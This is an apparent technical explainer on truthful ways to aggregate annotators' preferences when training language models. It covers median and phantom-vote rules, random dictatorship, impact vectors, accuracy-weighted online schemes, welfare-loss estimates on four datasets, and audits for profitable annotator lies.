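For developers who do not charge for influence, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only dictatorships, unless they give up one of its conditions. They can restrict what annotators want, let chance decide part of the outcome, or give annotators something other than the outcome to care about. Each available rule needs its own assumptions:

| Rule | What it needs |
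|---|---|
| Median setting on one scale | Every annotator has a favourite setting and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side |
| Median weight for each feature | Linear rewards, and a policy for every combination of feature levels |
| Separate vote on each choice between two responses | Linear rewards, and knowledge of the choices the model will face |
| Random dictatorship | A draw that nobody can influence, and a winner who gets exactly the policy they want |
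| Weights that follow accuracy | Annotators who want future influence, and later evidence of who was right |

### A median on one scale

Suppose a developer sets a chatbot's caution between 0 and 1, and five annotators' favourite settings are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. If the developer uses the average, 0.5, the annotator who wants 0.8 can report 1 and raise it to 0.54. If the developer uses the median, 0.4, that annotator can't gain by lying, because any report above 0.4 leaves the setting unchanged and any report below 0.4 moves it further from 0.8.

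This argument works if preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that an annotator's value rises up to their favourite setting and falls after it. An annotator who likes 0.8 best but prefers 0.3 to 0.4 does not have single-peaked preferences, and would gain by reporting 0, which moves the median from 0.4 to 0.3.

*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) studies rules in which people report only their favourite setting. If such a rule is truthful, treats people alike and never picks a setting when everyone prefers another, it must pick the median of the n annotators' reports and n − 1 fixed extra ballots. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) calls these ballots phantom votes and extends the description to rules that treat people differently.

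The developer can influence the result by choosing where to place the phantoms. With all four at 1, the median of the nine ballots is 0.9, the most cautious annotator's choice. Placing two at 0 and two at 1 gives the ordinary median of the annotators' ballots. Spacing them evenly, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, makes the rule proportional. If three annotators want 0 and two want 1, the setting is then 0.4, the fraction who want 1, whereas the ordinary median would be 0. Jennings and colleagues prove that this is the only proportional truthful rule.

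Like the bonuses in Roberts' formula, phantoms favour some outcomes without depending on the reports. A large bonus can override annotators who all agree, but n − 1 phantoms cannot. The median also doesn't depend on how strongly people feel, so no weighted sum of values reproduces it.

### One median per feature

With several features, the developer can take a separate median for each. This requires a broader version of single-peakedness: if one outcome lies between an annotator's favourite and a second outcome on every feature, the annotator must prefer it to the second. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, proved that with such preferences, every truthful rule that can select every outcome is a *generalized median voter scheme*, which decides each feature by its own variant of the median.

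In one simple variant, the developer uses a quota q and sets a feature to the highest level that at least q annotators want it to reach. With three annotators, a quota of two gives the median, and a quota of one gives the highest request. The quota can differ between features.

The separate decisions must also fit together. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges*, show what happens when they do not. In a version with AI, detail and warmth compete for space in a response, so their levels can add up to at most 1:

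| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1's favourite | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Annotator 2's favourite | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Annotator 3's favourite | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Result with quotas of two and one | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Result with quotas of two and two | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Every favourite is feasible, but quotas of two for detail and one for warmth produce an infeasible total of 1.125. Raising the quota for warmth to two solves the problem. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa prove that the truthful rules are exactly the generalized medians whose decisions always combine into a feasible outcome.

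Under such a limit on the total, a common quota q for n annotators and m features works only if mq is greater than (m − 1)n. For ten annotators and 15 features, q must be 10, so a single annotator can keep any feature low. Rules can still avoid full dictatorship, even when the feasible set has a very odd shape, but some of the rules in the 1998 paper give one person a great deal of power.

### Taking the median of learned rewards

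Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the median to the feature weights in annotators' linear rewards. Since annotators only answer comparisons, the developer has to estimate the weights first. The method is called *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, and it has five steps:

1. Fit each annotator's feature weights separately, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
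2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the weights behind the answers. The region shrinks as the annotator answers more comparisons, and it is wide for features that the comparisons rarely test.
3. Take one list of weights from each region and find the median weight for each feature. Collect every list of medians that can arise in this way.
4. Score each policy by its average reward under the least favourable of these medians.
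5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

For example, suppose the policy can set detail and warmth anywhere between −1 and 1, and the estimated weights are as follows:

| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Annotator 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Annotator 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |

If each estimate could be wrong by up to 0.5, each median weight lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The best policy then sets both features to 1 and scores 1 in the worst case. If the estimates could be wrong by up to 1.5, the medians might be negative, and the method sets both features to 0.

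Annotator 1 cannot reduce warmth by claiming a weight of −10, because the median stays at 1. The earlier lie, in which one of eleven annotators claimed a huge weight on a feature nobody cared about, doesn't change the median either. The other ten give that feature zero weight, so its median weight is zero.

The proof of truthfulness assumes that the attainable feature averages form a box, as they do here, so the policy can combine any level of detail with any level of warmth. The developer can then set each feature separately, to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative. With an odd number of annotators and no weights of zero, the median is positive exactly when most of the weights are. So with perfect estimates, the method amounts to a majority vote on whether each feature is good or bad. Annotators in the majority already get what they want,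 and those in the minority cannot change the result by exaggerating.

Estimation errors make this guarantee approximate. Suppose an annotator's true weight on warmth is 0.05 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The estimate has the wrong sign about 31% of the time. The annotator can make that mistake almost impossible by answering as if the weight were 1. The gain is small, because the annotator barely cares about warmth.

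### How strong the guarantees are

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an annotator can gain at most on the order of κ√(d/n) by lying, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. For 15 features, √(d/n) is 0.39 with 100 comparisons and 0.04 with 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The factor κ measures how poorly an annotator's comparisons cover the policies that training could produce. It has to account for every such policy, because a liar might steer training towards any of them. Annotators cannot influence κ, because the developer chooses which pairs they compare.

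Good coverage does not make κ small if there are many features. Suppose all 15 features range from −1 to 1, and the differences within the compared pairs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Then κ is √15, or about 3.9, and the bound becomes 1.5 for 100 comparisons and 0.15 for 10,000. The constants also grow exponentially with the largest possible reward. If rewards range from −3 to 3, the error bound for the estimates contains a factor of about 22.

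For k honest annotators, the loss in average value compared with the best policy is at most on the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where the k√(d/n) term also depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Adding annotators shrinks √(d/k) but increases k√(d/n). With 15 features, 100 annotators and 10,000 comparisons each, the two terms are 0.39 and 3.9. To bring the larger one down to 0.39, every annotator would have to answer a million comparisons. These are upper limits, and the actual loss could be much lower.

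The √(d/k) term has a more serious problem. It relies on a lemma that the median of the annotators' weights approaches their average as k grows, which is true if the weights are spread symmetrically but can fail if they are skewed. Suppose 70% of people give warmth a weight of 0.1 and 30% give it a weight of −1. The median is 0.1, so the method maximizes warmth, but the average is −0.23. Adding annotators would only make this result more certain. The method therefore converges to the best policy only if the median and the average agree, at least in sign.

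### When features trade off

The box assumption is demanding, since a box with 15 features has 32,768 corners and some policy must reach each of them. It fails whenever features compete. Suppose the chatbot can give either a detailed response with features (1, 0) or a warm one with features (0, 1), and the developer knows the reported weights exactly:

| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 5 | 3 |
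| Annotator 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Annotator 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Median of honest reports | 2 | 3 |
| Median if annotator 1 reports 0 for warmth | 2 | 0 |

With honest reports, the median weight is higher for warmth, so the chatbot gives the warm response, worth 3 to annotator 1. If annotator 1 claims not to care about warmth, the chatbot gives the detailed response, worth 5 to them. The total value falls from 9 to 8.

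Annotator 1 would gain nothing from this lie on a box, because the chatbot could be both detailed and warm. Here only the comparison between the two features matters, and annotator 1 can change it by misreporting their opinion of a feature they like.

The developer can repair this example by describing the choice with a single feature, detail minus warmth. The annotators' weights on it are 2, 1 and −4, so the median is 1 and the detailed response wins. This is a majority vote between the two responses, which nobody can manipulate. With three responses whose features form a triangle, changing the features doesn't help, because no change turns a triangle into a box. But if every decision is between two responses, the developer can hold a separate vote on each decision, regardless of how the features trade off.

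### The impact vector

Wojtowicz and colleagues summarize how a model chooses between pairs of responses with an *impact vector*, which has one number per feature. If the two responses have feature vectors x and y, and the model picks the first with probability p, that choice contributes (p − ½)(x − y). The impact vector is the average of these contributions over all the choices the model faces.

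Suppose half the choices are between the detailed and the warm response, which differ by (1, −1). The other half are between a full response, with features (1, 1), and a curt one, with features (0, 0), which differ by (1, 1). A model that picks the detailed response 90% of the time and the full one 70% of the time has an impact of

½ × [0.4 × (1, −1) + 0.2 × (1, 1)] = (0.3, −0.1).

An annotator's gain over a model that always tosses a fair coin is the sum of their feature weights, each multiplied by the matching one of these numbers. For annotator 1, with weights of 5 and 3, the gain is 5 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.2. Two models with the same impact therefore give every annotator with linear rewards the same gain, even if their answers differ.

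In this example the possible impacts form a diamond with corners at (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (−0.5, 0) and (0, −0.5). In general they form a *zonotope*, a convex shape made by adding line segments, one for each choice. A single linear reward model can produce any impact inside the shape if the deployed model picks responses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Impacts on the edges require some choices to be certain, so such a model can only approach them.

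Wojtowicz and colleagues use this picture to describe every truthful rule. The other annotators' reports determine a menu of impacts for each annotator, and the rule must select an impact that is every annotator's favourite on their own menu. Under such a rule, a lie can only get an annotator another item from the same menu, which they like no better. Conversely, for any truthful rule, the menu is everything the annotator could bring about by changing their report.

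These menus correspond to the price lists in a mechanism with payments, except that every item is free. Under a majority vote on each of the two choices, annotator 1's menu contains (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Annotators 2 and 3 disagree about detail and warmth, so annotator 1 decides that choice, but they both want the full response, so annotator 1 can't change that one. Annotator 3's menu has only one item because annotators 1 and 2 agree on both choices.

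The description is complete, but it does not give developers a method for constructing menus on which everyone's favourites coincide. Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that finding an explicit formula for all truthful lottery rules is a long-standing open problem, even with finitely many alternatives.

### Voting on each choice

A large family of rules is truthful without payments. For each choice the model will face, the developer works out which response each annotator prefers and combines these preferences as votes. The only requirements are that an extra vote never makes a response less likely to be chosen and that a unanimous vote settles the choice. The developer can combine votes differently for different choices.

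Such a rule is truthful because an annotator's total value is a sum over choices, and their vote on each choice affects only that part of the sum. The rule doesn't use the strength of preferences, so nobody gains by exaggerating it.

The votes may not fit any single ranking. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and each pair comes up equally often. The three feature differences add up to zero, so following the majority every time has zero impact. Every annotator values a model that does this the same as one that tosses a fair coin for every pair. For example, someone who values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0 gains 1 on each of the first two pairs and loses 2 on the third.

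To build such a model, the developer estimates each annotator's weights, uses them to predict the votes and sets a target probability for each choice. The developer then fits one linear reward model to these targets. As in pooled training, the best fit has the same impact as the targets if the training choices match those in deployment.

If the developer has to estimate the weights from noisy comparisons, the method has the same weakness as the median. An annotator who is almost indifferent could exaggerate their preference so that the developer doesn't misread which way they are voting.

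A chatbot also writes free text rather than choosing between two given responses. The developer could approximate such a choice by generating two candidates and letting the reward model pick one, but the annotators' reports must not influence which candidates appear. Otherwise a vote on one pair could change which pairs the model chooses between later.

### Random dictatorship in a single model

A random dictatorship is the special case in which each response's probability equals its weighted share of the votes, with weights the developer fixes in advance. Annotators don't need to know the weights, as long as the weights don't depend on the reports.

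Here is how it compares with majority vote for the three annotators above. The values are gains over tossing a fair coin.

| | Majority vote | Random dictatorship, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed response over warm | 100% | 67% |
| Full response over curt | 100% | 100% |
| Value to annotator 1 | 2.50 | 2.17 |
| Value to annotator 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Value to annotator 3 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

Annotator 3 loses the vote on the warm response but feels most strongly about it, and does better when a random draw sometimes favours them.

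The obvious way to implement a random dictatorship is to train a separate model for each annotator and draw one at random for each response. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can replace them all. The replacement is exact if the target impact lies inside the zonotope, and otherwise it can be as close as the developer likes. In an experiment on preferences over language model responses, they computed such a model for 2,387 annotators, using 15 features to describe each response.

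The single model gives each annotator the same average value as the draw would, though its individual answers may differ. That is enough if rewards are linear. If an annotator needs consistent answers, the developer can draw one person before release and deploy that person's model. This version does not need linear rewards, but the person drawn must get exactly the policy they like best, without a KL penalty.

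### When only random dictatorship remains

Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that randomizing the outcome helps little if people can have any preferences. His theorem covers rules that turn people's rankings of at least three outcomes into a lottery. If every ranking is possible, honest reporting always maximizes a person's expected value, and an outcome that everyone ranks first wins with certainty, then the rule must be a random dictatorship.

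Without the condition on unanimous favourites, the developer can also use what Kleine Buening and colleagues, citing Gibbard, call *duples*, which are rules that can only choose between two fixed outcomes. Every truthful rule is then a mixture of dictatorships and duples. For example, the developer could draw two of three policies at random and hold a majority vote between them. Nobody can gain by lying, but a policy that everyone likes best still loses whenever it isn't drawn, which happens a third of the time.

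Linear rewards allow more truthful rules because they rule out most rankings. With two separate choices, the model can follow four deterministic policies. If annotators could rank these in all 24 orders, Gibbard's theorem would apply. But an annotator with linear rewards who likes "detailed and full" best must like "warm and curt" least, since that policy gets both choices wrong. Only eight rankings satisfy this condition. A separate majority vote on each choice is then truthful and picks any policy that every annotator likes best, but it picks the detailed response every time rather than two-thirds of the time.

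Some structure in annotators' preferences is not enough to guarantee a truthful rule other than random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a 2002 result by Bhaskar Dutta, Hans Peters and Arunava Sen, who showed that only random dictatorships remain when preferences are strictly convex and single-peaked over a convex set of outcomes. An annotator with such preferences likes a compromise between two equally good outcomes better than either of them, whereas one with linear rewards values all three equally.

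### Adjusting weights over time

If developers collect feedback in many rounds, they can reward honest annotators with more influence later. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a scheme in which annotators report the probability that one response is better than another. The developer trains on the weighted average of these reports, deploys the model and later learns which response was actually better. The update is

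new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error),

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and α is a small positive number. An annotator who believes the probability is 60% and reports it has an expected squared error of 0.24. Reporting 100% raises the expected error to 0.40. More generally, reporting r when the true belief is b adds (r − b)² to the expected error, so honesty gives the highest expected weight.

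Truthfulness depends on the exact form of the update. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, May 2026) extends the scheme to crowdsourcing and shows that several similar methods reward lying. One is Hedge, a standard learning method that multiplies each weight by exp(−η × squared error). If η = 1, an annotator who believes the probability is 60% gets the highest expected weight by reporting about 68%. Another method estimates each worker's reliability from agreement with the others, so workers gain by following the majority.

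Hao and Duan measure performance by *regret*, the total squared error of the weighted average minus that of the best single annotator in hindsight. With N annotators and T rounds, regret is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For 50 annotators, this bound is about 0.42 per round over 100 rounds and 0.04 per round over 10,000. In the crowdsourcing experiments, the most accurate worker's share of the influence rises above 90%, which is close to a dictatorship, although the worker gains it through accuracy.

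The honesty result assumes that annotators care only about maximizing their total weight over all rounds. An annotator who cares about the policy itself may accept a lower future weight to influence it. With 50 annotators and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.19. At that value, if an annotator believes 60% each time but always reports 100%, it takes about 22 rounds for their expected weight to fall to half that of an honest annotator with the same beliefs. In the last round, lying carries no penalty because no later weight depends on the report.

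Whether the median is truthful also depends on what we assume annotators want. If they want the setting to be close to their favourite, as Moulin assumes, they report honestly. Hao and Duan's 2024 paper instead assumes that annotators want the developer to select their own report. Annotators then try to guess where the median will fall, and in equilibrium they all report the same number, which may be unrelated to what they believe.

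The scheme also requires a correct answer that the developer can learn later. This is realistic for the crowdsourcing platforms in the 2026 paper. A navigation service, for instance, can check reports of congestion against delayed data from road sensors. In the 2024 paper, the correct answer comes from customers' experience with the responses, so an honest annotator is forecasting what customers will like. Suppose an annotator prefers formal responses but knows that 80% of customers prefer informal ones. The annotator maximizes their weight by reporting a 20% probability that the formal response is better, so the developer learns nothing about the annotator's own preference.

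## Measuring the cost of truthfulness and the remaining incentive to lie

A developer can judge a finished pipeline by two numbers. The first is its welfare loss, the gap between the annotators' total value under the pipeline and the highest total any policy could give them. The second is the most any annotator could gain by lying, which is the smallest ε for which the pipeline is ε-strategyproof.

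In the example with three candidate policies, choosing the policy with the largest sum of reported values selects C if everyone is honest. C has the highest total value, 14, but annotator 1 can gain 4 by lying. A random dictatorship picks each policy a third of the time, for an average total of 12, about 14% below the best, and nobody can gain by lying. Payments would let the developer keep the total of 14 and remove the gain from lying, so this trade-off mainly affects pipelines without payments.

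### The worst case without payments

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof training method without payments loses at least (k − 1)/k of the best total, where k is the number of annotators. With ten annotators, it can lose 90%.

Their proof turns a voting problem into a training problem. It uses one prompt with m possible responses, each with its own feature, so linear rewards can give the responses any values. For every ranking, the proof picks one reward function that fits it. The favourite response is worth 1, the second choice 1 − δ, and the response in each later place j is worth δ(m − j), where δ is tiny. Annotators therefore value their top two responses at close to 1 and the rest at close to 0.

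A truthful deterministic method then gives a truthful voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem either one annotator dictates the result or at most two responses can ever win. Both cases can go badly:

- **One annotator dictates.** Suppose the dictator ranks x first and y second, while everyone else ranks y first and x last. The method picks x, which is worth 1 to the dictator and nothing to the others. With ten annotators and δ = 0.01, the total is 1, whereas y would give 9.99.
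- **Only two responses can win.** If all annotators share a ranking that puts both of these responses third or lower, the total is close to zero, although another response is worth 1 to everyone.

For methods that use chance, the proof relies on Gibbard's 1977 theorem, which shows that the only truthful methods are mixtures of dictatorships and duples (rules that can choose between only two fixed responses). Each of the k annotators now has a different favourite, but all share the same second choice. That shared choice is worth almost k in total, and any other response only about 1. No dictator picks the shared choice. A duple can, but if K responses could be the shared choice, at least one of them wins through duples with a probability of at most 2/K. With ten annotators and K = 1,000, the method achieves a total value of at most about 1.02 out of a possible 10.

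This second half of the proof requires many more responses than annotators. If 100 annotators judge only three candidates, a developer can ignore the reports and pick a candidate at random. This rule is truthful, and if no values are negative, its average total is always at least a third of the best total, far more than 1/100.

The argument also has a gap, because Gibbard's theorem assumes that honesty is best for every set of values that fits a ranking, while the construction guarantees this for only one set per ranking. The argument therefore does not cover lotteries that depend on how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. Deterministic methods are unaffected, because an annotator's ranking of two responses is enough to determine whether the annotator gains from a switch between them.

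If no values are negative, a random dictatorship that draws one of k annotators with equal probability achieves, on average, at least 1/k of the best total. The annotator drawn gets their favourite response, which is worth at least as much to them as the response with the best total. Each annotator is drawn with probability 1/k, so the bound holds even if nobody else likes the result. The average total is often much higher than the bound. In the three-policy example, the bound is a third of the best total, but the random dictatorship achieves 86%.

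The median method avoids the lower bound by assuming that the attainable feature averages form a box. Linear rewards alone are not enough, since the proof of the bound also uses them. In that proof, each response has its own feature and the averages form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, so more of one feature always means less of the others.

Even on a box, the median can lose a lot of welfare if opinions are skewed, as when a majority slightly likes warmth and a minority strongly dislikes it.

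### Why the baseline matters

In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik describe *distortion* as a worst-case measure of the welfare a voting rule loses when it uses rankings instead of the values behind them. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare as the gain over a model that chooses between two responses by tossing a fair coin, and this gain can be negative. They prove that random dictatorship has unbounded distortion under this measure. This does not contradict the guarantee of 1/k, which uses a different measure of welfare.

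Suppose one annotator prefers x to y by 10, and nine annotators each prefer y to x by 1. A random dictatorship picks x 10% of the time.

| | Total if the less-liked response is worth 0 | Total gain over a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick x | 10 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin | 9.5 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 9.1 | −0.4 |

The random dictatorship achieves 91% of the best total on the first scale but does worse than ignoring everyone on the second. The proof by Wojtowicz and colleagues uses the same kind of conflict, in which one person or a small group cares strongly about something that a large majority weakly opposes. They also show that the loss is small when annotators' feature weights are all close to the average.

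Comparisons don't determine the level of anyone's rewards, so the zero on the first scale is arbitrary. Adding 100 to all ten annotators' values would raise the random dictatorship's score from 91% to 99.9% without changing any response. The gain over a coin toss would stay at −0.4. A percentage loss therefore means little unless the developer also states the baseline, such as a coin toss or the model already in use.

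### The cost on four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues used real choices to estimate how much of the best possible gain over a coin toss a random dictatorship would lose. They first fitted a linear reward to each person's comparisons, then calculated the loss from those rewards. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a choice, so a margin of 60 points corresponds to an 80–20 split.

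| Dataset | What people chose between | Features | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients who need a kidney | 5 | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Two language model responses | 15 | 60 points | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 7 | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Two groups in a trolley problem | 20 | 41 points | 41.8% |

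The more people agree, the less value a random dictatorship loses. If every choice split 80–20 and everyone cared equally, it would pick the majority's response only 80% of the time and lose 40% of the gain. The loss on Community Alignment is smaller, probably because choices that divide people evenly have less total value at stake.

These losses are measured against a model that maximizes total value, which most developers do not have now. A developer who switched from pooled training to a random dictatorship would lose nothing if annotators answered without noise and each supplied an equal share of the labels on every choice, because each person then gets the same value under both methods. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that it is unclear whether standard training satisfies users on average.

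Some people can be worse off even when the total is high. Among the 2,387 Community Alignment annotators, some were worse off than with coin tosses under all three methods: maximizing the total, pooled training and the random dictatorship. When people's choices were nearly free of noise, value varied least between annotators under the random dictatorship.

To prevent such harm, a developer can maximize the total while guaranteeing every annotator a minimum value. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to annotators who would otherwise fall below the minimum. On Community Alignment, a higher minimum reduced average welfare more, and a few annotators accounted for most of the reduction.

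The figures for Community Alignment depend on how well 15 features describe a response. Wojtowicz and colleagues computed the features by passing each response through a language model and projecting the result onto 15 interpretable dimensions. The fitted rewards correctly predicted 74.5% of choices held back from fitting, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a squared term for each feature raised accuracy to 77.3% but made the predicted probabilities worse. If the squared terms belong in people's rewards, a developer who left them out would lose 4.0% of the best gain. This check can't detect concerns that none of the 15 features capture.

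Errors in the fitted rewards can also make people look more divided than they are. They partly cancel when the developer adds up everyone's rewards, but not in a random dictatorship, which uses only one person's estimated rewards at a time. This may inflate the estimated cost of truthfulness, especially for Moral Machine, where the fitted rewards predicted only 60.1% of held-back choices. The kidney estimate is more trustworthy because its fitted rewards were 87.8% accurate. The kidney participants gave different answers 6.9% of the time when they saw the same question twice, so no model could predict them perfectly.

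### Auditing for profitable lies

The largest gain from lying is harder to calculate than the welfare loss, because an annotator can lie in endless ways. A developer can estimate it by simulating lies:

1. Fit a reward function to each annotator's answers, and treat it as that annotator's true reward.
2. Generate honest answers from these rewards, run the pipeline, and record how much each annotator values the resulting policy. Average over several runs, because the answers are noisy.
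3. Choose one annotator and generate their answers from a false reward function, leaving everyone else's answers unchanged.
4. Run the pipeline again and score the new policy by the annotator's original reward function.
5. Repeat this for other lies and other annotators. Record the largest gain and how much the lie changed everyone's total value.

The lies from earlier examples are a good starting set:

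| Lie | What the annotator does | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | Always chooses the response they prefer, however slight the preference | Pooled training with noisy answers |
| Burying a rival | Ranks the main competitor of their favourite last | Pooled training, if the model then gives the top-scoring response |
| Claiming an irrelevant feature | Claims to care about something that nobody values but that their preferred response has | Adding up separately fitted rewards |
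| Inventing a dislike | Treats a feature they don't care about as a fault | Adding up separately fitted rewards, and MaxMin-RLHF |
| Hiding a liking | Claims not to care about a feature they like | Median weights, if features trade off |

The audit has to include the deployed policy. Burying, for example, hurt the liars when the model chose responses according to the fitted probabilities, but helped them when it always gave the top-scoring response. An audit of the reward model alone would not distinguish these cases.

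Retraining a language model to test every lie would take too much compute. The developer can instead sample a fixed set of responses to each prompt and calculate their probabilities from the fitted rewards, using the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. This shows how each lie would change the model's behaviour if training worked perfectly, so the most profitable lies are worth confirming with full training runs.

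The simulated liar also knows everyone else's answers, which a real annotator rarely does. In a more realistic version, the liar sees the answers of a random half of the other annotators and picks the lie that works best against them. That lie is then tested against all the other annotators.

An audit is useful even for methods with a proven guarantee. For example, the proven limit on the gain from lying under the median method can be too large to be reassuring. The gain in simulations may be much smaller, or it may be larger than expected if the features don't form a box.

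### What an audit can miss

An audit finds only the best lie that the developer tried, so the maximum gain from lying may be higher. An and Du describe auditing voting rules with deep learning as part of a growing research field. A similar search could adjust the false reward function step by step to increase the liar's gain, instead of testing a fixed list of lies.

The audit also tests only one set of reports from the other annotators, but strategyproofness must hold for every possible set. A rule may look safe because one response is far ahead in the current data, yet be easy to manipulate when annotators are more evenly divided. Repeating the audit on random subsets of annotators would reveal some of these cases.

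Testing one annotator at a time misses coalitions, such as the two annotators who had to act together to bury A. Community Alignment has about 2.8 million possible pairs of annotators, so a developer would have to focus on likely groups, such as people with similar fitted rewards or the same employer. The audit should also test cases where one person uses several accounts or labels more comparisons than the others, since either can increase that person's influence without any false answers.

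Errors in the fitted rewards can make an ineffective lie look profitable or hide one that works. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how reliable such estimates are by splitting each annotator's comparisons in half and estimating from each half how much every annotator's participation helped or harmed each of the others. On Community Alignment, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39. An auditor could use the same split, choosing the best lie with one half of the data and measuring its gain with the other.

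More data will not improve the audit if annotators are already lying. Suppose annotator 1 has submitted the false values (13, 0, 0) and policy A has won. The audit treats these values as true, so annotator 1 appears to have their favourite policy already and nothing to gain by lying. Developers should therefore fit the rewards to answers that annotators gave when they had no reason to lie, for instance in an earlier study that did not affect any model.

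### When a manipulable rule is the better choice

A rule that rewards lying can still produce more welfare than a truthful one, depending on how likely people are to lie and how much their lies would reduce welfare. In the three-policy example, maximizing the sum gives a total of 14 if everyone is honest and 11 if annotator 1 lies. The random dictatorship gives 12 either way. If q is the probability that annotator 1 lies, maximizing the sum gives 14 − 3q on average, which is better than the random dictatorship whenever q is below two-thirds.

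The same calculation works for Community Alignment, where the random dictatorship loses an estimated 26% of the best gain. If lying would destroy half of the best gain, maximizing the total would be better as long as the chance of lying is below 52%.

Some lies that benefit the liar do little damage overall. In the example with brief, detailed and useless answers, both groups had a reason to lie, but total value fell by only about 4% when both did. In another case, one annotator in eleven destroyed almost all the value by claiming to care about an irrelevant feature. The audit should therefore record the change in total value as well as the liar's gain.

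For crowdworkers on a flat wage, a manipulable rule with high welfare is usually the sensible choice, since they have little reason to steer the model. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't consider strategic misreporting a major problem for current chatbots, but they expect it to matter more as AI makes more consequential decisions. A few hospitals sharing one model already have much more to gain from misreporting. If they won't accept charges, a truthful rule may be worth a considerable loss of welfare.

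The average total also leaves out who is harmed by lying. When annotator 1 lies in the three-policy example, annotator 2's value drops from 5 to 0. A manipulable rule favours people who understand it and have the time to exploit it. The false answers also remain in the dataset for later users.

Protecting people from harm can create a reason to lie. Suppose a model makes two kinds of choice equally often, and everyone except one annotator strongly prefers the first option in both. That annotator prefers the first option by 2 in one kind and the second option by 1 in the other. If the model always picks the first option, the annotator is on average 0.25 better off per choice than with coin tosses, so a rule that nobody may do worse than with coin tosses doesn't change the model's choices.

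If the annotator instead claims to prefer the first option by only 0.1 where they agree with the others, they appear to be worse off than with coin tosses. To protect them, the developer has to reduce the probability of the first option in the disputed choices from 100% to 55%. This raises the annotator's true gain from 0.25 to 0.475 and leaves everyone else worse off. A developer may still want the minimum, because without it some people would be worse off than if the model had ignored everyone. A developer who uses it should include this lie in the audit.
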